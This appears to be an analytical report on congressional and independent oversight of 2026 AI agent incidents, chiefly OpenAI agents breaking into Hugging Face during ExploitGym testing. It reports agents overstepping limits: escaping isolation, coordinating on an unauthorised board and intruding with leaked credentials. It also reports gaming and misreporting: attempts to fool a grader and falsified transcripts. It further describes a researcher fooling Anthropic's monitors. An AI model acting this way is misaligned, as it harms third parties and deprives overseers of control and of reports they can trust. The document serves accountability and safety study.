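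Above all, people other than Huang held evidence about the diversion of Nvidia's chips. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Huang defended Nvidia by saying it did not know about the diversion, and that a Republican senator responded by demanding Commerce Department letters that would show what the government had told the company. House investigators could also question Nvidia's general counsel separately, the day after they questioned Huang. A committee that doubted Anthropic's account of the espionage campaign, or wanted to test Saunders's claim that engineers could have stolen OpenAI's models, had no comparable letters to request from another department and would have had to start with the developer's own logs.

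## METR's investigations of frontier developers in 2026

In 2026, METR's staff worked inside frontier developers and saw unreleased models, internal incident reports and agent transcripts. In May, METR published its Frontier Risk Report on AI agents at four companies. In August, it published an investigation of the Hugging Face incident with Redwood Research. On 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate subcommittee about the incident and about patterns across the industry (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026).

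### The Frontier Risk Report of May 2026

For the Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models, read the models' written reasoning and see some nonpublic information, such as how their staff used the models. METR argued in its *Progress Report* (2026), an update for its donors, that periodic assessments of a whole company are more promising for this kind of risk than the usual assessment of one model at its public release. A company can use a model internally well before releasing it, so an assessment at release may come too late.

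METR investigated whether agents inside a company could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It organised its evidence by means, motive and opportunity.

METR studied the agents' means using six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's infrastructure. It found that when progress was easy to check, agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They did much worse at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary.

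METR's evidence on motive included 44 documented incidents, drawn from companies' public reports and private disclosures and from cheating in METR's own tests. METR rated how far each agent had knowingly gone beyond what the user wanted and how much it had done to avoid detection. Agents that faced hard tasks routinely deceived users or overstepped limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

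To test the opportunity for misbehavior, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. The result is less serious than it sounds because the monitors did not cover the researcher's notes and brainstorming, whereas the models of the time had to do their hard thinking in written reasoning, which a company can monitor. METR judged that monitors with access to the researcher's notes would have caught the plan almost immediately.

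METR concluded that agents at the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could then approve which nonpublic evidence it released, according to a METR social media thread reproduced in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. This rule probably helped persuade four competitors to take part, but it limits what legislators can conclude from the incidents. Those published are neither a complete count nor a random sample, since companies may differ in how hard they look for incidents, how many they report privately and how many they let METR publish. A company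 that features often may simply have been more open than its rivals. The incidents are good evidence that agents do these things, but they cannot be used to estimate how often or to rank the companies.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether an agent can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public. The other was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not plan to release. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and ran the agents in an environment it believed was isolated from the internet.

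Agents reached the internet on 8 July. They later found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed and used them to begin breaking into the company's systems. OpenAI later reported that, between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. On 19 July an OpenAI security tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. Staff investigated and on 20 July found evidence that OpenAI's agents were probably the attackers. OpenAI said so publicly the next day.

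About two months after METR's warning, OpenAI's agents attacked another company for three days without OpenAI knowing. They were not a rogue deployment in the strict sense, because OpenAI had launched them itself.

### Three visits to OpenAI

On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation of how its agents had behaved. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, who was working under contract to METR. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes their access in unusual detail.

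OpenAI defined the period in scope as 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the data that the investigators reviewed came from the final week, 7 to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions had the agents received?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. How did they collaborate?
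7. Did the nature of ExploitGym contribute to their behaviour?

The first six resembled questions that METR had proposed for such investigations in an earlier post. OpenAI asked for the seventh.

The original plan allowed two days on OpenAI's premises. The investigators started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and a partial reconstruction of the messages that agents had sent one another. They asked for more, and OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and a full copy of the message board, which arrived late on the final day. In their first draft, the investigators told OpenAI they could not draw confident conclusions because they had little time with the larger datasets and did not know how complete those datasets were.

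OpenAI invited the investigators back for 5 and 6 August. By tracing messages to the agents that wrote them, the investigators found that their transcripts, about 285 in all, contained only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated the analysis and put the share at roughly 30 percent. OpenAI had selected the transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, so they probably gave a skewed picture of what the agents did the rest of the time.

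For the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it had found with a simple search for agents that used the message board. Some were already in the earlier set, and the total came to about 1,300, all with the agents' raw written reasoning. The investigators tested the collection by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agents behind them. They found the exact action that produced 93 of the messages and an agent that had probably written or generated another six, but could not explain the last one. They estimated that they had a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board that week.

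The extra four days changed the findings. The investigators did not discover until the third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts. They also learned that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of some large project, was an agent's name. A report based on the two days first planned would have omitted one of the most serious findings and been wrong about who was coordinating much of the work.

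As usual, METR took no payment but accepted free use of the developer's models, which Wijk and colleagues valued at roughly $400,000.

OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could broadly describe the scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other nonpublic information. It also commented on successive drafts. The published report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". The noted exceptions include some context on how OpenAI trained and used the internal model. The private version had more than a hundred direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the published version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others.

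The redaction statement is valuable because in it the investigators stake their reputation on the claim that nothing essential is missing from the published text. But it covers only redactions, not any evidence that OpenAI never showed them.

### Findings about the agents

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unauthorised message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Once the attack accelerated, more than 90 percent of the agents then active on the board joined in.

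The trouble began with impossible tasks in ExploitGym. Its makers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its targets unintentionally can't be attacked through the specified flaw. Agents given impossible tasks looked for other ways to pass, and within hours of setting up the board they had worked out how to produce the expected answer to any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that an automated grader would read their transcripts and fail them for getting the answer that way.

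The agents therefore spent much of their joint effort looking for ways to fool this grader, and the investigators concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI was not using such a grader at all. The agents could have received a perfect score by submitting the answers they already had.

The agents were well organised, though they sometimes got in one another's way. One sent hundreds of assignments to others, which often passed parts of the work on. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing so that the others could learn from the results. In their written reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but they went ahead because they expected it to help the group. The investigators searched for agents that had tried to warn a human and found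 none, though between three and six had briefly considered it.

The attack slowed early on 12 July, when many of the agents, including its main coordinators, stopped running simultaneously. The investigators think an outside process probably killed them, but do not know which one. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI had still not recognised the attack as its own, so its monitoring did not help end it.

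### Limits of the evidence

The counts of messages and participants are probably close to right, because the investigators had a copy of the board and checked how complete their transcripts were. Their account of why the agents acted as they did is less certain.

At least 96 transcripts, or about 7 percent, contained false records of what an agent had done. All the examples the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler falsification that they had failed to detect. The agents' reasoning suggested that they were trying to deceive the automated grader rather than people, but the false records could still mislead people who rely on the same transcripts.

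The investigators also could not run the internal model, which accounted for about 95 percent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI told them that its own researchers had no access either. The company had reported shutting down the model's work and locking away its weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) by 23 July. This was a sensible precaution, but it kept the investigators from repeating the test under other conditions to learn what might have made the agents stop or go further. They also had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to request each dataset.

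The three investigators had six days and could not read all 1,300 transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. They delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages. These agents made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were summarising. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, running about 5 percent of the agents involved. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have detected them.

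Even with this help, the investigators were short of time. They ran twelve searches across the full set of transcripts for particular kinds of behaviour, but did not have time to read and use much of the analysis from three of them, including the search for attempts to evade security checks.

The agreed scope excluded several questions that a legislator would especially want answered. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the intrusion, the quality of the company's own investigation or its planned fixes. They also did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The scope also excluded the agents' use of unauthorised message boards in training, which had been going on since May, and the continuation of their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems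 after 13 July. An investigator with legal powers could have pursued these questions without OpenAI's consent.

### OpenAI's technical report

OpenAI published its own account, the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on the same day, 26 August. It was 37 pages long, and the METR and Redwood report was 91 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI had read the investigators' drafts and drew on their work, but the investigators had not seen OpenAI's report and did not check it.

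| Subject | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Main period | 7 to 13 July | May to late July |
| Agents' reasoning and cooperation | Detailed, with many quotations | Brief |
| Intrusion into Hugging Face | Main steps | Detailed technical chronology |
| Warnings that OpenAI missed | Outside the scope | Several admitted |
| Causes in training | Outside the scope | Discussed, with data from training runs |
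| Attacks on OpenAI's own systems | Mostly outside the scope | Described |
| Planned fixes | Outside the scope | Described at length |

OpenAI's report contains the facts most damaging to the company's management. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed agents reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a monitoring tool issued an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after heavy agent traffic had knocked out an internal service, staff discovered that the service had an unauthorised user and that its attacker had administrator-level control. OpenAI made repairs and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, but agents were on the internet again the next day.

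OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. It also wrote that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood how significant the agents' communication was. Like Anthropic's admissions about the 2025 espionage campaign, these admissions are credible because they are embarrassing. But METR and Redwood did not check whether the list of missed warnings is complete, or what the staff on call knew when they let the June test continue. A committee could ask for the internal messages from those days.

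OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to assist its outside lawyers and help validate the company's main findings. OpenAI could therefore try to withhold some of CrowdStrike's work by claiming attorney-client privilege.

The two reports differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI said the agents were trying to find or steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues thought the agents already had the answers and were mostly seeking information about the grader. The agents downloaded private benchmark files, which fits OpenAI's explanation, but those files might also have helped them understand the grading. Wijk and colleagues' explanation seems more convincing because it accounts for why the agents kept going after they could produce any answer they needed. If it is right, better protection of answer keys would not have removed the agents' main reason for attacking.

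OpenAI and the investigators also appear to disagree about the falsified records. OpenAI wrote that no attempt it had observed affected the logs that "our graders or monitors ultimately see". The investigators found altered results in transcripts that OpenAI had given them. Both could be right if OpenAI's graders and monitors use a different record, but a committee should ask whether they do, because the answer would show how far anyone can trust transcripts as evidence. OpenAI also reported that an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, while the investigators wrote that it found two.

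The reports largely agree on the role of ExploitGym. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Impossible tasks clearly contributed to the misbehavior. However, OpenAI also described agents in May that tried to get around restrictions during ordinary training exercises, including a spreadsheet task with inaccessible files. Some training exercises rewarded agents for getting around restrictions, which reinforced the habit. The flaws in ExploitGym therefore better explain when the agents misbehaved than why they were disposed to.

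Forlini pointed out that OpenAI's report omitted the prompt its researchers gave the agents, and the company did not respond to her question about it. The report also contained no code, whereas Hugging Face's account of 29 July included code and evidence from its systems. The investigators supplied some of the missing detail. They reported that the instructions told agents to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail, so the agents had not simply misunderstood a vague request.

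In its report, OpenAI said it was tightening network restrictions, extending its monitoring of models' reasoning to training and testing, and setting rules for when staff must pause an experiment. It also claimed that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI was judging the system against an attack it already understood. According to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026), METR's review of OpenAI's internal monitoring in October 2026 found several new weaknesses, and OpenAI said it had since patched all those affecting its production safeguards, though METR had not verified the patches.

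### Independence under company terms

OpenAI set the dates of METR's August investigation, selected the first data and could redact the result. The investigation's questions required OpenAI's approval, and the company commented on the emphasis and tone of the drafts. A critic could reasonably say that this much control meant the investigation was not independent.

The investigators gave this criticism some support. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues wrote that METR's work depends on strong relationships with companies, and that they were aware they might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. These concerns affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stood by their conclusions and were honest in disclosing the pressure, but readers cannot tell which passages would otherwise have been harsher.

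In the investigators' defence, OpenAI let them return twice after they told it that its data was inadequate, and the larger dataset led them to the falsified transcripts. They published this finding, along with the scale of the attack and an explanation of the agents' motives that differed from OpenAI's. A company that wanted only reassurance would probably have stopped after two days. But Hugging Face had already made the breach public, so OpenAI's openness is weak evidence of what a developer would do about an incident that no outsider had noticed.

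The terms of METR's investigations can vary widely. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. A veto is still worse than a right to redact, because the public might never learn that a vetoed review existed.

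The authors expected different terms in future. In mid-October, Anthropic was giving METR's researchers employee-level access to internal systems (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). For two publications in November, METR also had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

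METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the danger that AI could greatly speed up AI research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of mid-July was low. But it thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold, a judgement that a reviewer beholden to the company would be unlikely to publish.

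METR's other publication, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows that greater access does not guarantee that an evaluator can publish its evidence. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This reason is plausible, since competitors would want details of how a laboratory speeds up its research, but readers must still take METR's word for much of the reasoning.

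Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators at OpenAI, thinks the difficulty goes beyond access. Writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she worried that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies was premature because companies do not make standardised safety claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. If she is right, an evaluator's conclusion is much more like an expert's judgement on disputed evidence than an accountant's opinion, and other experts need to see that evidence too.

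METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Congress, unlike other readers, can demand trade secrets, so members could use the table to ask Anthropic for the missing evidence.

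## Congressional letters to OpenAI and Anthropic, August and September 2026

A member of Congress can ask a company for facts or documents by letter, without a committee vote. Between late July and mid-September 2026, lawmakers sent OpenAI at least five letters about the Hugging Face incident and sent Anthropic two about similar incidents involving its models.

The first letter came on 31 July from Andy Ogles, the Republican who had chaired the June hearing on AI and cybersecurity, and Delia Ramirez, the senior Democrat on his subcommittee. They asked Sam Altman for a briefing in a two-page letter that had no list of questions (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026).

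### The House Democrats' letters of 10 August

On 10 August, 29 House Democrats sent OpenAI a more detailed letter. They were led by Representative Doris Matsui and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus and whose office (2026) posted the letter online. The group asked the company to release its logs of the incident publicly and to answer 23 numbered questions, with 33 lettered parts, by 24 August.

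Twenty-two of the 29 also sent Anthropic a letter with 17 questions and the same deadline, which Casar's office (2026) also published. On 30 July, Anthropic had disclosed that three Claude models had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests and broken into the systems of three organisations, the first in April. Irregular, an external evaluator, had supplied the test environment. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left it connected to the internet, although the models had been told in their instructions that it was not.

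In a third letter, Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) asked House Speaker Mike Johnson to arrange open hearings where the chief executives of the largest AI companies would testify under oath and independent experts would also appear. The nineteen signatories, all Democrats, also raised the threat of mass job losses from AI, so the hearings they wanted would probably have covered much more than the incidents.

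The signatories could only request answers because their party was in the minority, and neither company had a legal duty to reply. Stanciuc (2026), in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*, noted that they could not convene a hearing, compel a witness or issue a subpoena. Those decisions belonged to Johnson and the Republican committee chairs. Johnson had met Altman in June and called the meeting very good and productive.

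### The evidence the members wanted

Most of the questions were requests for one of five kinds of evidence. One kind was about other agent incidents, meaning events in which an AI agent acts outside what its developer or user authorised.

| Evidence | Examples from the letters | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline | When an agent reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems; when OpenAI noticed | Hugging Face could date the intrusion into its own systems, but only OpenAI could date its own discovery |
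| Decisions | Who assessed the models' risk, and when; whether anyone had warned the company | Only the company, apart from what current or former staff might reveal |
| Monitoring | Whether OpenAI monitored agents under test by default; what Irregular logged | OpenAI for its own systems; Anthropic and Irregular for theirs |
| Other agent incidents | How often an internal model had exceeded its authority in the past year | Mostly only the company, though victims and outside researchers may discover some cases |
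| Documents | Logs, task prompts, scoring incentives and the models' written reasoning | Mainly the company; METR and Redwood had seen part of OpenAI's material, under its terms |

The requests for counts were probably the most valuable. The members asked OpenAI how many times in the past year an internally deployed model or agent had acted outside its authorised boundary, and whether each case arose in training, testing or ordinary work. They asked Anthropic nearly the same question. METR's Frontier Risk Report could not show how common such incidents were. Comparable counts from two companies would have begun to show this, although they would still depend on how hard each company had looked for incidents.

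Some questions about decisions were also well designed. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the company's policy on which safeguards a dangerous capability requires. The members asked how OpenAI had classified the models under it, "at what capability level, on what date, and by whom". An answer would give a committee a name and a date to check against internal messages. METR and Redwood could not have supplied this information, because the terms of their investigation excluded OpenAI's safeguards.

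The most technically demanding question went to Anthropic. The company had classified its incidents as operational failures rather than alignment failures (failures in what a model is trying to do), on the grounds that the models wrongly believed their internet access was simulated. The members pointed out that the published evidence for this belief appeared to be the models' written reasoning, and that Anthropic had found that such reasoning often omits what drives a model's behaviour. They asked whether Anthropic had tested the belief in other ways, such as by examining the models' internal activity or rerunning the tests with changes. If not, they asked, "what makes a transcript-only inference strong enough to carry the classification?" A senator would struggle to explain this question and get a proper answer in five minutes at a hearing.

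Other questions were weaker. The members asked both companies to commit to guardrails that would "guarantee an incident like this does not happen again", but no careful engineer could promise that. They also wrote to OpenAI more than two weeks before the detailed reports came out, and in their timeline questions they assumed that a single agent had carried out the attack, when about 700 had taken part. At a hearing, a member who learned of such an error could have changed the question on the spot.

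A few questions were based on press reports. According to Reuters, monitoring systems had been disconnected in some of OpenAI's earlier tests, and an agent had left notes on how others could free themselves from the company's internal constraints. The members asked OpenAI to describe every such case. Their letter added no evidence for the reports, but it made it easier to notice if OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied them.

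### The companies' replies

Anthropic replied on 24 August, the deadline, and OpenAI replied a week late, on 31 August. Casar's office published both replies on 2 September through links in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). Casar wrote back to each company the same day, calling its response insufficient.

OpenAI mostly referred the members to material that was already public: a talk at the Black Hat security conference, a blog post, the METR and Redwood report, and technical reports by Hugging Face and the software company JFrog. It also said its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). It said it would monitor its models' actions more closely and had made the internet harder to reach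 during safety tests.

OpenAI's statement to House Democrats that it was building an automated shutdown capability added little to the public record. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) noted that OpenAI had already described the work in its own report. For the time being, researchers and security engineers received automated alerts and were to pause the activity manually unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

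In his answer to OpenAI, Casar (2026) listed nine matters that he considered unresolved, including:

- how many times OpenAI's models had gained unauthorised access to the internet from training or testing;
- the reported cases of disconnected monitoring, which no OpenAI document had confirmed or denied;
- how OpenAI had classified the models under its Preparedness Framework;
- whether it had shared information with law enforcement or any government agency;
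- the exact prompt and scoring incentives, which both August reports described but neither released.

The list is fairly persuasive because each item corresponds to a question the members had asked in August. OpenAI had acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" in a footnote to its reply, but did not describe or count them, though the members had asked for a number.

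Casar had a weaker case on the logs. The members had asked OpenAI to publish them, but logs of a successful attack probably contain working intrusion methods and private data belonging to Hugging Face and its users, so OpenAI had a legitimate reason to refuse. The members had not asked for a confidential copy, which OpenAI would have had less reason to withhold.

In its reply, Anthropic described some of the models' reasoning. The company wrote that Mythos 5, one of the three models, had recognised that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, but had "nonetheless convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". Anthropic also described follow-up experiments, including rerunning parts of the tests and testing what the models believed. The members had asked for this kind of evidence, but Casar (2026) complained in his answer that Anthropic had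 said very little about the results.

He also wrote that Anthropic had failed to answer most of the questions fully. Like OpenAI, it had given no count of unauthorised actions by its internal models. Anthropic had found its three incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs, but it had not fully explained which period, models and types of test these covered. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether three is close to the full total or only the number found in one part of the company's testing. Anthropic also said that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the behaviour. Casar objected that nobody outside the company could evaluate this claim without the logs. By then, Anthropic had promised to work with METR on an independent review, which might let at least one outside organisation evaluate it.

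Writing to both companies at once let Casar use OpenAI's disclosures to question Anthropic. OpenAI had admitted in its August report that staff noticed the agents' unauthorised communication in late May, so Casar asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had seen unusual network traffic before 23 July, when Anthropic began its review. He also asked Anthropic to commit to a report as detailed as OpenAI's. A company that discloses more than its rivals normally attracts more criticism, and questions like these shift some of that pressure to the rivals.

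Casar faulted Anthropic for not addressing the question about network traffic, which he misidentified as question 4 of the August letter. Question 4 asked whether anyone had warned the company that it was at risk of such an incident. The mistake is minor, but anyone can find it by comparing the two letters, and can find a company's evasions the same way.

Casar gave both companies until 15 September to answer in full. Neither appears to have published a second reply.

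### The senators' letters in September

Josh Hawley, a Republican, was in a stronger position than the House Democrats because he chaired the disaster management subcommittee of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. On 9 September he wrote to Altman to open an investigation. Solender and Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he wanted answers to 16 questions by 1 October, along with a wide range of documents about the incident and OpenAI's internal policies. Kapko (2026) added in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* that the request covered detailed internal communications and company leaders' reasons for their decisions. These records could show what OpenAI's staff knew when they let the tests continue in June.

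Hawley called it "reckless" for OpenAI to continue testing after it detected the agents' behaviour. Stanciuc (2026), in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, observed that the evidence for this charge came from OpenAI's own account. The company does not dispute the sequence of events but says its staff did not understand the significance of the early signs. Messages from the time would be much stronger evidence for or against that explanation than an executive's recollection months later.

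Hawley's other main complaint, that OpenAI "redacted many important details", is harder to assess. The METR and Redwood investigators had vouched for most of the redactions in their own report, but they had not checked OpenAI's redactions, which removed the prompt. Hawley also asked Altman, "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?" This is mostly a legal question that Congress, not Altman, can settle.

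Two Senate Democrats made their own requests in the same week. In a letter dated 9 September, Blumenthal (2026) sent OpenAI seven questions, due on 24 September. Outside researchers had recently found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Reuters' *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* reported that the agents had used more than ten other websites. Blumenthal asked for a complete list of these websites and the date OpenAI first learned of them, because the researchers suspected that it had known about the German site by June.

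He also asked whether OpenAI had denied METR and Redwood any information they requested. This was one of the few questions that METR and Redwood could also answer, so a committee could ask both sides and compare their accounts. Blumenthal wrote that OpenAI had allowed the investigators data on only a single week. That was nearly accurate for the data, but the period they had agreed to cover was longer.

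Blumenthal also asked how OpenAI had assessed the effect of design changes in GPT-6 Astra on the company's records of what agents do and how they reason. OpenAI had released the model on 3 September and disclosed that it was "less monitorable" than earlier models. Safety researchers had warned that the changes could make abuse harder to detect. If later models write down less of their reasoning, or conceal more of it, investigations like METR and Redwood's will have much less evidence.

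Senator Chris Van Hollen instead called on Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information that would let them assess the risks of OpenAI's models. This may have been the most practical request, since an agency's technical staff could examine the information and ask for more. ABC News reported in *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) that OpenAI's spokesperson responded to the senators' inquiries by referring to the company's "extensive investigation" and its published report.

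No fuller response to Hawley, Blumenthal or Van Hollen appears to be public. OpenAI may have refused, answered in confidence or briefed the senators' staff in person, and outsiders cannot tell which. When Hawley demanded documents from technology companies about their chatbots in 2025, he invited them to discuss a confidentiality agreement for proprietary material, according to his office's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025). Such an agreement may well produce better documents, but it prevents other legislators and external evaluators from checking them. At a public hearing, everyone can at least see when a witness declines to answer.

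### Letters compared with hearings

Letters, like questions for the record, are better than spoken questions for obtaining dates, counts and technical detail. Their questions are numbered, so anyone with both the letter and the reply can see what was not answered. Casar compared OpenAI's reply with his questions in two days.

Following up is much slower by letter than at a hearing. More than five weeks passed between the first House letters and the deadline for answers to the second, while a witness at a hearing would face the equivalent follow-up within seconds. A company can also spend most of its reply to a long list of questions on the easy ones. A reply that lawyers have reviewed may be accurate in every detail and still mislead. Members also cannot use a letter to question the engineer or manager who made a decision.

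The legal risk of a false answer may differ too. Hawley opened his inquiry as a subcommittee chair, so the law against wilfully false unsworn statements probably covers replies to it. The House Democrats wrote as individual members, so that law probably doesn't cover replies to them, though a false reply could still damage the company's reputation.

Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, joined a letter from several states to OpenAI in August and followed it with a subpoena on 24 August, according to the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026). Marshall demanded all documents related to the hack, details of every employee involved in training the model, and the names of anyone who had raised concerns beforehand, Gizmodo (2026) reported. OpenAI had until 14 September to comply. The House Democrats had also asked about earlier warnings, but they could not compel an answer.

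A committee can offset some of the weaknesses of letters by sending its questions first and then asking a witness in person about whatever the company left out. The schedule in September 2026 made this difficult because Blumenthal's deadline fell six days before the Senate hearing on AI agent attacks, and Hawley's fell the day after it.

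## The Senate hearing of 30 September 2026 on AI agent attacks

On 30 September 2026, a Senate subcommittee questioned five witnesses about the Hugging Face incident and what Congress should do before the next one. Two ran the external evaluators METR and Apollo Research. None worked for a frontier developer, although the chairman had invited Sam Altman of OpenAI.

### The subcommittee and the panel

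The Subcommittee on Disaster Management, District of Columbia, and Census held the hearing, titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks", according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026). This is an odd subcommittee to examine how a company trains and tests AI models. It probably did so mainly because Josh Hawley chairs it, and chairs choose the subjects of their hearings. Three weeks earlier, he had opened his inquiry into OpenAI, citing what he called "new, disturbing evidence", as Reuters reported.

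The remit fits part of the problem. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that AI companies had disclosed several cases in which their models hacked outside systems, including government websites. Hawley spoke of agents that might crash a hospital's emergency room or shut down a bank, which would be disasters in the ordinary sense. The remit has much less to do with why OpenAI's agents misbehaved.

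The hearing came a day after President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson met privately with AI executives. The White House announced that the executives had signed a commitment to certain safety values. Trump called the commitment "morally binding", while LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* described its testing regime as voluntary. Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, told the hearing that Congress could not rely on the companies' voluntary commitments and had to ensure that these were not "just empty declarations".

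All five witnesses testified under oath:

- Chris Painter, the president of METR
- Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive and co-founder of Apollo Research
- Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit that forecasts the development of AI
- Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University
- Kurt Gaudette, a senior vice president of Dragos, a company that protects industrial control systems from hackers

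The panel covered agent behavior and the law well. But nobody from Hugging Face was there to describe how the company found the intruders or what the attack cost it, and no federal official could say what the government had known.

### Painter on the Hugging Face incident

Painter, the witness closest to the facts of the incident, told the senators in his introduction that policymakers need "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed from AI systems". He then covered the incident, patterns across the industry, and ways to anticipate future incidents.

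Most of Painter's figures matched the August report by METR and Redwood, including the 1,200 agents on the unauthorised message board and the 700 that joined the attack. The exception was the number of agents OpenAI launched. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reported that Painter testified to about 10,000, whereas the August report put the number in the tens of thousands.

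The difference affects how common the behaviour looks. The share of agents that joined the board was 12 percent if OpenAI launched 10,000, but at most 6 percent if it launched 20,000 or more. Painter may have been counting only part of the testing, or Liu may have misheard, since the same article garbles one of Ohm's sentences. The subcommittee could resolve the discrepancy with a question for the record.

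Painter was not one of the three people who examined the transcripts at OpenAI, so he was reporting his colleagues' findings. This is a small weakness, because he leads the organisation and could answer for its methods. One of the investigators had also published the same two figures in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026). Her account shows that Painter reported the figures accurately but does not independently confirm them, because both accounts rest on the same records from OpenAI.

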